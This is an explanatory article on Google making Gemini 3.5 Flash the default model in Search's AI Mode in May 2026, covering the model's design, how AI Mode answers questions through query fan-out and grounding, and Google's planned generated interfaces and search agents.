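# Gemini 3.5 Flash as the default model in Google Search's AI Mode

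## What did Google change in AI Mode in May 2026?

AI Mode is the conversational part of Google Search. The user types, speaks or photographs a question, and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) writes a reply with links to web pages. The user can then ask a follow-up. AI Mode uses Google's own Gemini models. On 19 May 2026, at its yearly developer conference, I/O, Google made the new Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode worldwide. Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaced it as the default on 12 November 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*).

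### AI Mode, AI Overviews and the list of links

Google Search still returns a ranked list of links. Since 2024, Google has also placed an AI Overview above that list for some queries. This is a short AI-written summary with links, which Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls a "snapshot". It appears automatically when Google's systems expect it to help, and users can't turn it off. Google suggested the Web filter, which shows only text links, to users who wanted an off switch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* (2024).

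AI Mode is a separate page where the user deals "almost exclusively with AI" (9to5Google, 2025). People reach it through a tab beside Images and Videos, from the home screen of the Google app, or by asking a follow-up question under an AI Overview. Google meant it for questions that used to take several searches. *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* gives the example of comparing how a smart ring, a smartwatch and a mat under the mattress track sleep. AI Mode runs several related searches at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out, and the model writes the comparison from the results, so the user doesn't have to open a series of links and compare the devices. The user can then ask what happens to heart rate in deep sleep without explaining the subject again.

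AI Mode shows a set of web links instead of an AI answer when confidence in the answer is too low, according to Google's help page. Google also says AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different text and links in each, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site.

### What a default model is

AI Mode's search bar contains a menu of models. In June 2026, Google's help page described two choices, "Fast" for most questions and "Pro" for the hardest. AI Mode uses the default model when the user hasn't chosen one.

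Many people could not choose a model. The Pro option required a personal Google account, had a daily limit and worked only in English. Google did not offer it in any European Union country, although AI Mode ran in nearly all of them, so a user in Germany or Poland got the default. A change of default matters more than a new menu option because it reaches people who do not know the menu exists.

The names on the menu come from the tiers in which Google releases its models. Flash is the fast general tier, Pro is larger and slower, and Flash-Lite is the cheapest. The number gives the generation, so Gemini 3.5 Flash is newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro but belongs to a lighter class. (Google also sells subscriptions called AI Pro and AI Ultra. These are payment plans, and a subscriber to AI Pro can use Flash models like anyone else.)

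A model processes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Training creates the model, and inference is running the trained model to produce an answer, which happens for every reply in AI Mode. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It plans, uses a tool such as a search engine or a code editor, takes in the result and continues until the task is finished.

### The announcement of 19 May 2026

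Elizabeth Reid, the vice-president in charge of Search, announced the change in Google's blog post *A new era for AI Search*. She wrote that from that day Gemini 3.5 Flash was "the new default model in AI Mode for everyone globally", and described it as "our newest Flash model delivering sustained frontier performance for agents and coding". The industry uses "frontier" to describe the most capable models available at a given date. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the model in the conference's opening speech, which Google published as Pichai (2026), *I/O 2026*.

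The switch in AI Mode took effect immediately and required no subscription. Google's model announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, says the model also became the default in the Gemini app, Google's separate chat assistant. The change seems to have taken longer there. Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* (2026) describes the model as available to everyone in AI Mode but still "rolling out" in the app.

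"Everyone globally" meant everyone in the countries where AI Mode was available (PPC Land, 2026). That was most of the world, since AI Mode had passed 200 countries and territories in October 2025, according to Google's *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* (Budaraju, 2025). The largest gap in Western Europe was France, which received AI Mode and AI Overviews together on 22 July 2026, two months after the announcement, according to Sortiraparis' *Google Overview lands in France* (2026). Mainland China was not on Google's list either.

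Google often releases a new Gemini model to developers first as a "preview", a trial version that it may still change, but Gemini 3.5 Flash skipped that stage. The software developer Simon Willison noted this on the day of the release in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Willison, 2026), and also remarked on how many of its own products Google was moving to the model. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the reference page for business customers, lists the launch stage as "GA" (general availability) and gives the same date, 19 May.

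The absence of "Preview" from Gemini 3.5 Flash's developer name probably made little difference to people using Search. The previous Flash model still had that label in May 2026, five months after Google had made it the default in AI Mode. The label matters more to companies that build products on a model and want some assurance that it will stay the same. The order of release stood out more, because Google moved AI Mode's free default to generation 3.5 while the larger Pro model of that generation was still in internal use. Google promised the Pro model for the following month.

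Reid's post covered much more than the model, including some products that were not yet available to the public. The table separates what users received on 19 May from what Google promised. The timings come from Reid's post and Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

| Part of the announcement | Timing | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as default model in AI Mode | 19 May 2026 | Everyone with access to AI Mode |
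| Follow-up questions that lead from an AI Overview into AI Mode | 19 May, on desktop and mobile | Everyone with access to both |
| A larger search box that also accepts files, videos and browser tabs | Rollout began 19 May | All countries and languages with AI Mode |
| Personal Intelligence: answers that draw on the user's Gmail and Google Photos, if the user connects them | Expansion began 19 May | Nearly 200 countries and territories, without a subscription |
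| Information agents that watch the web for news on a subject | Summer 2026 | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers first |
| Help with more kinds of booking, including phone calls to businesses | Summer 2026 | Users in the United States |
| Layouts and simulations that the model codes for a single question | Summer 2026 | Everyone, free of charge |
| Small custom apps, such as a fitness tracker | "Coming months" | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States first |

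Phone users had been able to go from an AI Overview into AI Mode since January, so this part of the May update was new mainly for desktop users.

The lower half helps explain why Reid highlighted the model's skill at coding and long agent tasks when its daily work is answering search questions. Google Search was about to start running agents and writing small programs for its users, and Reid named the model's coding ability as the basis for the generated layouts. On 19 May itself, though, the new model did the same job in AI Mode as the old one.

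### Did all of Google Search now run on the model?

Some press coverage claimed more than Google had. Mousicos (2026) wrote in *Google Search Will Now Be Completely Powered by AI*, for the business technology site Tech.co, that Gemini 3.5 Flash "will now completely power Google Search". The headline of Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Now Powered By Gemini 3.5 Flash With New Agentic Features* (2026) suggests the same, but the article's first sentence correctly limits the change to AI Mode.

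The mistake came from the opening of Reid's sentence, "we're upgrading Search with Gemini 3.5 Flash", which on its own suggests the whole search engine. Later in the sentence, Reid specified that the model became the default in AI Mode. Reid also wrote that users would continue to get a range of results, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s New Search Box Hands Queries To AI Agents, I/O Reveals* reported that standard results still appeared alongside the AI features.

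AI Overviews had a separate default model. Google's *Just ask anything* announced their worldwide move to Gemini 3 in January 2026, and Reid's post in May named no new model for them. Someone who read the summary above ordinary search results on 20 May therefore had no reason to think that Gemini 3.5 Flash had written it. In France, Google Search had neither AI feature until July, so people there were not using a "completely" AI-powered search engine in May.

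### The models before it

Google launched AI Mode on 5 March 2025, a little over a year before the change, as an experiment in Labs, its programme for unfinished features. Google invited subscribers to its paid AI plan first. At launch, AI Mode used a custom version of Gemini 2.0.

On 20 May 2025, at I/O, Google began opening AI Mode to everyone in the United States without a Labs sign-up. That same week, it introduced a custom version of Gemini 2.5 in both AI Mode and AI Overviews, according to Google's *AI in Search*. One announcement therefore covered both features, which may have contributed to the confusion a year later.

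In July 2025, Google began letting American subscribers in the Labs experiment select Gemini 2.5 Pro for difficult questions, as TechRadar's *Google AI Mode is getting a bigger AI brain from Gemini* describes. According to Fortune (2025), Google added Gemini 3 to AI Mode in November on the day of the model's release, the first time it had put its latest model into Search so quickly. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 was an option for paying subscribers, and everyone else stayed on the older default.

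That default changed on 17 December 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Flash and began making it the default in AI Mode globally. Users in the US without a subscription could now also choose Gemini 3 Pro, labelled "Thinking with 3 Pro" in the menu. Gemini 3 Flash remained the default for five months, until Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it. Both times, Google gave the new Flash model to all AI Mode users on its release day, without first offering it as a paid option.

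Earlier in 2025, Google described the versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 in Search as "custom", but in December 2025 and May 2026 it dropped that word and named the Flash model that developers could also buy. Search may have stopped using special versions, or Google may only have stopped mentioning them. If Search still uses a special version, tests of the model that developers use may not show how well AI Mode performs.

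### How many people the change reached

Google said that by May 2026 AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users and its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Pichai said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. The two totals measure different behaviour, because AI Overviews appear above the results automatically, while AI Mode requires at least one tap.

Four doublings in a row multiply the number of queries by sixteen, but the count started from an experiment for paying subscribers, and Google then opened the service to one country after another. Reid did not say how many queries there were.

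PPC Land reports that AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users in February 2026. If it had already reached Google's headline figure of a billion monthly users by then, the average user would have visited on about two days that month (75 million times 30, divided by a billion, is 2.25). The monthly total was presumably lower in February, so the average would have been somewhat higher, but most users still seem to have visited only occasionally.

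PPC Land also cites Datos, a firm that records the browsing of a sample of users. Datos found that AI Mode accounted for less than 0.2% of desktop search activity in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. That figure leaves out phones and every other country, and it measures a share of search activity, whereas Google's count of a billion was of people who had used AI Mode at least once in a month. Both figures can be true if a very large number of people used AI Mode occasionally and did most of their searching elsewhere.

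## What kind of model is Gemini 3.5 Flash?

Gemini 3.5 Flash takes in text, images, audio and video and produces text. It is a reasoning model, so it can write out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Google built it on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash, and has published little about how the new model works internally. Most public information about it comes from model cards, the short documents in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes a model's design, limits and test results.

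### Inputs, outputs and limits

The model accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens at a time and can write up to 65,536, according to Google's specification page. The input limit covers everything the model works from, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any web pages returned by a search. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, discussed limits of one or two million tokens in the Latent Space podcast interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, and gave a thousand pages of text or several hour-long videos as examples of what people might put in.

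Gemini 3.5 Flash can accept a long text and still miss things in it. In its model card, the score on a test of finding passages in long texts falls from 77.3% at 128,000 tokens to 26.6% at a million. An ordinary search question, even with the web pages retrieved for it, is probably much shorter than either length.

Gemini 3.5 Flash can't generate images or sound, but it can write code that a browser can run as a chart or simulation, as in the layouts Google planned for Search.

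The model's knowledge cut-off is January 2025, about sixteen months before its release and shortly before AI Mode's launch. Without search results, it would probably have had no information about AI Mode. Google's developer guide recommends connecting the model to Google Search for anything recent.

Willison noted that the model also launched without "computer use", the ability to operate a computer from screenshots. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced it as a built-in tool on 24 June. The May model card already included a score on a test of this skill, so the model could probably do it before Google offered the tool to developers.

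### What the model cards disclose

The model card for 3.5 Flash refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) for architecture, training data and hardware. That card covers the hardware but refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for architecture and training data. Readers who want to know how Google designed 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, therefore end up with a description of a Pro model from November 2025.

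Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. Its training data included public web documents, code, images, audio, video, licensed material, data from users of Google's products and text generated by other AI models. Google then trained it further on instructions and human preferences, and with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

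Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a form for the European Union, lists 3.5 Flash as a member of the "Gemini 3 Pro family". According to the form, the training data included users' chats with the Gemini app and artificial data, some of which Google generated with Gemini 3 models. The form covers the whole family, so it doesn't show which sources Google used for 3.5 Flash.

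The model cards describe 3.5 Flash as "based on" Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 3 Flash as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, but don't define the term. It probably means more than fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change a model's size, so it would not turn a large Pro model into a smaller Flash model.

Google's usual method for that is distillation, in which a small model learns from the predictions of a large one. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The text alone gives the small model one correct ending. The large model might give Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2% (these numbers are invented), and the small model learns to reproduce these probabilities. Dean said that this extra information gets a small model "very close" to the performance of the largest.

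Four days before the launch, Tulsee Doshi, who heads product for the Gemini models, said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The Model Eats the Scaffolding* that Pro influences Flash and Flash influences Flash-Lite in this way. Google also scales up a Flash recipe to make a Pro model. It has not named the model or models it distilled into 3.5 Flash.

### How a mixture of experts works

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens, and then a network processes each token separately. This network usually holds most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token goes through the whole network.

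A mixture of experts has many smaller networks, called experts, in place of the single one. It also has a router, which works as follows for each token:

1. The router calculates a score for every expert from the token's list of numbers.
2. It selects the few experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. The selected experts process the token, and the others do nothing.
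4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight, adds the results together and passes the sum to the next layer, where another router makes a new selection.

For example, if the router selects experts 7 and 23 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the output is 0.6 × (output of expert 7) + 0.4 × (output of expert 23). Training adjusts the routers and experts together. An expert doesn't necessarily specialise in a subject that a person would recognise, such as law or cooking.

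This example of the benefit uses invented numbers, not Gemini's. Suppose a model has 20 billion parameters that every token uses, and 100 experts with 2 billion parameters each, counted across all layers. The total is 20 + 100 × 2 = 220 billion. If the routers select 5 experts for each token, each token uses 20 + 5 × 2 = 30 billion parameters, or about 14% of the total. With 200 experts, the total would rise to 420 billion, but each token would still use 30 billion.

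A larger mixture of experts can therefore store more without doing more arithmetic per token. It needs more memory, though, because any token may require any expert, so the chips have to hold them all. Latent Space's notes on the Dean interview mention sparse models with trillions of parameters that use 1–5% of them at a time. Google has not published the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash uses.

### How large is the model?

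Google has not disclosed the model's total number of parameters or how many experts it has. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists the training methods and architectural details as undisclosed. Outsiders' estimates of the total range from about 250 billion parameters to several trillion.

One circulated figure, 1.2 trillion parameters, comes from press reports about a different model. According to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, Bloomberg reported that Apple would get a Gemini model of that size for its own products, including Siri. Apple and Google disclosed no technical details. TechTalks' *A few interesting observations on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) then repeated speculation that Gemini 3 Flash fit the same description. This is weak evidence about Gemini 3 Flash, and even weaker evidence about Gemini 3.5 Flash.

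The estimate of several trillion parameters comes from an online forum and is based on the speed of Google's chips. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory. Sparsity does little to reduce this reading on a busy server, because the tokens of many users together use most of the experts. The estimate assumes that Google ran the model on its seventh-generation TPU, which has 192 gigabytes of memory and can read 7,400 gigabytes per second. Reading the whole memory takes 192 ÷ 7,400 = 0.026 seconds, so each user would get about 40 tokens per second. A technique that predicts several tokens at once might triple that to 120.

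Gemini 3.5 Flash was faster, at 200 to 300 tokens per second by the forum's figures, so its parameters could fill only part of each chip's memory. If each chip held 30 gigabytes of parameters, a group of 64 chips would hold 1,920 gigabytes, enough for roughly 2 trillion parameters at one byte each. Google can also link the chips in larger groups.

This calculation gives the largest model the chips could run at that speed, but Google could have run a much smaller one. Another forum estimate put the total at 250 to 300 billion parameters, with 10 to 16 billion in use per token. It was based on a newer chip, the TPU 8i, and a model small enough to fit on one. The two results differ about sevenfold, largely because their writers made different assumptions about the hardware.

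### From small model to middle tier

The name "Flash" is a poor guide to the model's size. Google's first Gemini models were called Ultra, Pro and Nano, and Google later added Flash as a smaller, faster tier. It then stopped offering an Ultra model and added Flash-Lite below Flash, which left Flash in the middle of the range. Doshi said Google introduced Flash-Lite because it saw large-scale demand for such a model. Logan Kilpatrick, Doshi's colleague at Google DeepMind, called the names "marketing" and said the Pro models had grown over time while keeping the same name.

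Flash models have also become more capable. Dean said that for several generations the new Flash had matched or beaten the previous Pro. According to Search Engine Journal, distillation made this possible without making Flash more expensive to run. Google nevertheless charged customers three times as much per token for 3.5 Flash as for Gemini 3 Flash, and in its developer guide it recommended Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for simple, high-volume work.

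The DeepLearning.AI article concluded that Flash now had more in common with Sonnet, Anthropic's middle tier, than with the company's smaller Haiku models. That fairly describes Flash's place in Google's range. However, its higher price is poor evidence that the model is larger, since Google may have raised the price because of high demand or to earn more per token. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* called 3.6 Flash the company's "workhorse model" and presented 3.5 Flash-Lite as the most cost-effective model of the 3.5 generation.

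### Thinking levels

Developers can choose how much Gemini 3.5 Flash thinks before it answers. The model's parameters are the same at every level, but at higher levels it tends to write more thinking tokens, the text it produces for itself before the visible answer. It also tends to use tools more often. Google gives developers this advice:

| Thinking level | Recommended use |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Chat, quick factual answers and simple tool use |
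| Low | Code and agent tasks with fewer steps, and writing or analysis that needs some thought |
| Medium (default) | Most tasks, including complex code |
| High | Complex reasoning, hard mathematics and the most difficult code or agent tasks |

Gemini 3 Flash used the high thinking level by default, so a developer who switched to 3.5 Flash without setting a level moved to medium, which Google describes as faster and cheaper. The minimal level doesn't guarantee that thinking is off, because the model may still reason briefly about a complex task.

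The level matters in a search product because thinking delays the answer. At 200 tokens per second, 1,500 thinking tokens would take 7.5 seconds.

### Thought preservation

Thought preservation keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation. Without it, a model answering a follow-up question has the previous questions and answers but may lack the reasoning behind those answers. For example, a model comparing sleep trackers might rule out one device because of its poor battery life without mentioning this in its answer. If the user then asks about that device, thought preservation keeps the reason available to the model.

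Google sends the model's thinking to a developer's software as encrypted "thought signatures". The software can send these back with the full, unaltered conversation, or use a newer Google interface that preserves the thinking automatically. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 has a similar feature.

Google says the feature improves performance on complex tasks with several steps, such as repeatedly correcting a program, but may increase token use. If the model writes 1,500 thinking tokens for each question and all of them are kept, it has 7,500 extra tokens (5 × 1,500) to process by the sixth question.

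### Which version did AI Mode run?

Google has not said which thinking level AI Mode used, whether it preserved thoughts between questions, or whether it ran a version of the model tuned for search. The medium default applies to developers who don't choose a level, but Google could set a different level in its own products.

AI Mode may have used a lower level. Doshi said that when a change made a model slower, live experiments in Search showed the harm even if the answers were "hugely better", because users weren't willing to wait. Google also recommends the minimal level for quick factual answers, which many searches call for. AI Mode could still have used a higher level for harder questions.

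The evidence on whether Google tuned 3.5 Flash for Search is mixed. The model card lists AI Mode as one of the places where Google offers the model, alongside its developer services. Kilpatrick also described the difficulty of building for Search, developers, cloud customers and the Gemini app "all at the same time", which suggests that they shared a model. But Google does make specialised versions. In July it announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it had fine-tuned to find and fix security flaws in software. Similar tuning for Search could have changed the length and style of the answers, or how readily the model declined a question, without changing the underlying architecture.

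## How does AI Mode use the model to answer a question?

In AI Mode, the model turns the user's question into several searches, Google's search systems fetch pages and data, and the model writes a reply from the results. Google explains the main parts of this process to website owners in *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*. Google doesn't publish how many searches it runs for each question, how much text the model reads or whether one model does all the work.

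Suppose a parent in Manchester asks AI Mode in July 2026, "Which of Lisbon, Kraków and Athens is cheapest for a family of four for a week in October, and which have direct flights from here?" Probably no single web page answers that.

### Turning the question into searches

The model first works out what the parent means. "Here" is Manchester, if AI Mode has the user's location. "Cheapest" probably refers to the whole trip, not just the flights. The parent hasn't said which week or how old the children are, so the model has to assume these details or cover several cases. Google doesn't document this as a separate step, but a reasoning model probably does it in its thinking tokens. When Google brought Gemini 3 Pro to AI Mode in November 2025, it said the model better understood the intent and nuance of a request.

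Query fan-out comes next. Google defines it as a set of related searches that the model writes and that run at the same time. Its example is a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides for lawns, for ways to remove weeds without chemicals and for ways to prevent them. For the trip, it might write three searches per city:

- return flights from Manchester in October
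- a week's accommodation for four people
- the cost of meals and local transport

That makes nine searches (a made-up number, since Google gives none). Running them together saves time. If each took half a second, nine in a row would take 4.5 seconds, but nine at once would take little more than half a second. In a May 2025 description quoted in Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*, Google also stresses that the searches go out simultaneously.

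Some questions are harder to split into separate searches. If the parent asked for the cheapest city and a good rainy-day museum there, the choice of museum would depend on the price comparison. The model could search for museums in all three cities in advance, or read the first results and then search again. Google's guide mentions only simultaneous searches, so a second round is an inference, though an agent would normally work that way.

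### Retrieving pages and live data

Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages for AI Mode from the Search index, Google's stored record of the web. A page can appear in an AI answer only if it is in the index and could appear in normal results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. The site's settings in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, must also allow it to be included in Search's AI features. If a holiday rental company has opted out, AI Mode can't show its pages, even if they have the lowest prices.

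AI Mode also uses data that Google collects by means other than reading web pages, because some information, such as air fares, can change between the time Google reads a page and the time a user asks. Its answers can include product listings supplied by sellers and business details supplied by local businesses. For restaurant and ticket bookings, Google's *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* lists four sources: live browsing by Project Mariner (an agent that operates websites), direct connections to partners such as OpenTable and Ticketmaster, Google Maps, and the Knowledge Graph (Google's database of facts about people, places and things).

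Google had also been adding travel features to AI Mode. It expanded AI travel planning to more than 200 countries in November 2025, according to PPC Land. *Google brings trip-planning features to Search's AI Mode* (Holt, 2026) reported that a flight price tracker, hotel booking and a view of costs in miles or points were coming in August 2026. AI Mode would probably use Google's own flight data for the parent's question in July, but Google doesn't say which sources it uses for which kinds of answer.

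### Why the model needs grounding

Basing the answer on this retrieved material is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. Gemini 3.5 Flash needs it for this question because the model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, 21 months before the family wants to travel in October 2026. Airlines open and close routes between seasons. Without grounding, the model could at best list the direct flights from around the end of 2024, and it might present them as current.

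Grounding adds the current timetable to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model doesn't retain the timetable, and another user's question about the same flights an hour later needs a new search. Google can therefore keep answers up to date by updating its index, which it does anyway, instead of retraining the model.

A grounded answer can still draw on the model's memory. PPC Land describes the answer as coming from the retrieved material "rather than from parametric memory alone", where parametric memory is what training stored in the model's parameters. For example, the idea that a family of four often needs two hotel rooms might come from memory, while the room price comes from a page. Combining the two can make an answer more useful, but it also makes the answer harder to check, because both kinds of statement look the same unless one has a link. A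 grounded answer can also be wrong because it repeats a mistake from a retrieved page.

### Writing the answer and handling a follow-up

Google says its systems review "the specific information" in the retrieved pages. It also tells site owners that they don't need to split their pages into small pieces for AI, because its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. This suggests that the model often receives passages rather than whole pages, although Google doesn't say so outright.

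The model then has to combine the passages. Suppose they list the family's flights at £440 for Lisbon and £520 for Kraków, and a week's accommodation, meals and transport at £1,470 for Lisbon and £980 for Kraków. Kraków is the cheaper trip overall, at £1,500 against £1,910, but a model that had searched only for flights would have recommended Lisbon.

The answer includes links to pages that support it. Google's guide doesn't explain how AI Mode matches a link to a sentence. The model could add the links as it writes, or other software could add them afterwards by comparing the answer with the retrieved pages.

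The parent might now ask, "What about the last week of the month?" This question is unclear on its own, and a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so Google's software has to send the earlier conversation with it. The model can then infer that the parent still means three cities, four people and October. It would have to search for flights and accommodation again but could probably reuse the cost of meals. Google says the user's context carries over and the links become more relevant as the conversation goes on.

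Even when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the default, another model may have written the reply. During the summer, Google added the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to Search for some AI Overviews and AI Mode answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *August 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). Google might send easy questions to Flash-Lite and harder ones, such as planning a trip, to 3.5 Flash, but the report doesn't give the rule for choosing between them.

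### The example question

Any estimate of the time, money or energy that an AI Mode answer takes depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Google publishes no such figures for AI Mode. The calculations in later sections therefore use one assumed case, the example question, with 20,000 tokens read, 1,500 thinking tokens and 500 answer tokens. The trip question could plausibly produce these numbers:

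| Part | Tokens | How the trip question could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's instructions to the model and descriptions of its tools | 2,000 | A few pages of text |
| The question, the user's location, the date and similar details | 500 | The question itself takes up about 40 |
| Retrieved passages | 17,500 | 25 passages of 700 tokens, from nine searches |
| **Total read** | **20,000** | About 15,000 English words |
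| **Thinking** | **1,500** | Interpreting the question, writing the searches and comparing the costs |
| **Answer** | **500** | About 375 words, enough for a short comparison |

The length of the question has little effect on how much text the model reads. AI Mode queries are on average three times as long as conventional ones, according to PPC Land, but even the parent's 25-word question makes up only about 0.2% of the total. Nearly all of the text is retrieved, so the total depends on how many passages Google gives the model and how long they are. It would be closer to 5,000 tokens with five short passages and could exceed 50,000 with several whole web pages.

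The number of thinking tokens is the least certain of the three figures. The model might write almost none at the minimal thinking level, but a hard comparison at the high level could take many thousands. The figure of 1,500 assumes that the question needs some planning and arithmetic and that users don't like to wait.

The example also assumes that the model processes each piece of text only once. If the model searched, read the results and then searched again, it would have to process some of the same text twice, unless Google's servers had stored the computation from the first pass. For a follow-up question, the model would also have to process the previous question and answer, and perhaps the old passages.

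### Deep Search

Deep Search uses the same method on a larger scale. When Google announced it for AI Mode in May 2025, it said Deep Search runs dozens or even hundreds of searches for one question and returns a longer report with links. AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers got it that July, according to Google's *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search*. It would be excessive for planning a week's holiday, but it might help a family compare schools, rents, taxes and visas when deciding which of the three cities to move to.

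In the example question, nine searches bring in 17,500 tokens of text, or about 1,900 each. At that rate, 200 searches would bring in about 390,000 tokens. This would fit within Gemini 3.5 Flash's input limit, but the model finds passages less reliably in very long texts. A system built on it would probably work better if it took notes on each group of results and wrote the report from those notes. Google hasn't said whether Deep Search does this.

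### Why a search engine wants a model built for agents

Query fan-out is a simple form of agent work. A model writes a search request in a format that other software can read. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A coding agent does much the same when it runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the code. In both cases, the model has to choose a tool, write a valid request and decide whether the result is good enough.

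Training a model for one of these jobs therefore probably helps with the other. Google says 3.5 Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use. Google also tuned the model together with the harness of Antigravity, its platform for developers who work with agents. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop, passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Google said it was bringing Antigravity into Search as well, so people using Search would also be served by the model and harness it had tuned together for developers.

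AI Mode was already using query fan-out with Gemini 2.0, so ordinary questions don't require a model as specialised as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents and generated layouts that Google planned for Search were a stronger reason to use it, and it had to run them cheaply enough for Google to offer them to everyone.

### Interfaces that the model codes for one question

A generated interface, which Google calls "generative UI", is a page that the model designs and codes for a single question. A user who asks how a mechanical watch works might get a moving diagram instead of a paragraph. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2026) mentions a mortgage calculator that compares loan terms. For the trip, AI Mode could make a table with a slider for the number of nights, so the parent could see how long a stay would make another city cheaper.

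Google first released the feature in AI Mode in November 2025, to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States who selected "Thinking" in the model menu. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), a post on Google's research blog, explained how it worked. Gemini 3 Pro received the user's request along with long instructions on planning, design and common mistakes. It could use tools such as web search and image generation, and it then wrote the code for a complete web page. Small programs corrected frequent errors before the page reached the user's browser.

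*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, describes the experiments more fully. The team took 100 random prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and excluded eight. For each remaining prompt they prepared five kinds of answer: the generated page, plain text, text with headings and tables (the usual chatbot format), the top Google Search result, and a website made for that prompt by a freelance web developer. Two human raters compared each pair of answers, and each rater chose one or neither.

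Raters preferred the generated page to the usual chatbot format in 82.8% of comparisons and preferred the chatbot format in 13.9%. They preferred the generated page to the top search result 90% of the time. When the generated pages were compared with the developers' websites, raters chose the websites in 50% of comparisons and the generated pages in 35.3%, and were neutral in the rest. For a set of prompts that asked for information, which is closer to what people type into a search engine, the preference for generated pages rose to 90.5%.

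These differences are large, but the researchers had prepared all the pages in advance, so the raters didn't have to wait for them. The system often took a minute or two to make a page, though showing the page while the model was still writing it cut the wait by about half. The raters judged which answer they preferred, and an attractive page can contain wrong information. Google researchers ran the study on a Google product, but they published the developers' websites so that others could make comparisons.

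The study predates Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it tested earlier Flash models. The table shows their Elo scores, which the researchers calculated from the raters' choices using a rating system from chess. A model with a 100-point lead over another would be expected to win about 64% of their comparisons.

| Model that wrote the pages | LMArena prompts | Information prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1,707 | 1,739 |
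| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,654 | 1,579 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,624 | 1,578 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,333 | 1,362 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1,183 | 1,243 |

On the information prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's generation mattered much more than its tier, and 2.5 Flash scored more than 200 points higher than 2.0 Flash on both sets of prompts. On the LMArena prompts, 29% of the pages from 2.0 Flash had errors, while Leviathan and colleagues recorded none for 2.5 Flash. So Google had good reason to expect that a new Flash model could make these pages for everyone without the expense of a Pro model.

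Speed was still a problem, because a model writing 200 tokens per second would take 50 seconds to produce a page that needed 10,000 tokens of code. In May, Google described Search as "assembling components" such as tables, graphs and simulations. That may mean that the model combined ready-made parts and wrote only the code specific to the question, which would be much faster. Search Engine Journal noted that the usual result was a custom layout, with an interactive tool only when Google's model determined that one would help.

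### Agents that keep searching

An information agent repeats a search in the background and tells the user when something changes. The parent could ask AI Mode to watch for flights to Kraków below a certain price. Google said that users could create an agent by adding "keep me updated" to a search, and could see their active agents in AI Mode's side panel. The agents search news sites, blogs and social media posts, as well as Google's live data on shopping, finance and sports.

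These agents could create much more work than ordinary questions do. An agent that checked for changes every hour for 30 days would make 720 checks from a single request. Google hasn't published how often the agents run, and simpler software could do most of the checking and call the model only when it found something new. Even so, the cost of each run matters more when runs can start without anyone typing a question, which is another reason to use a Flash model.

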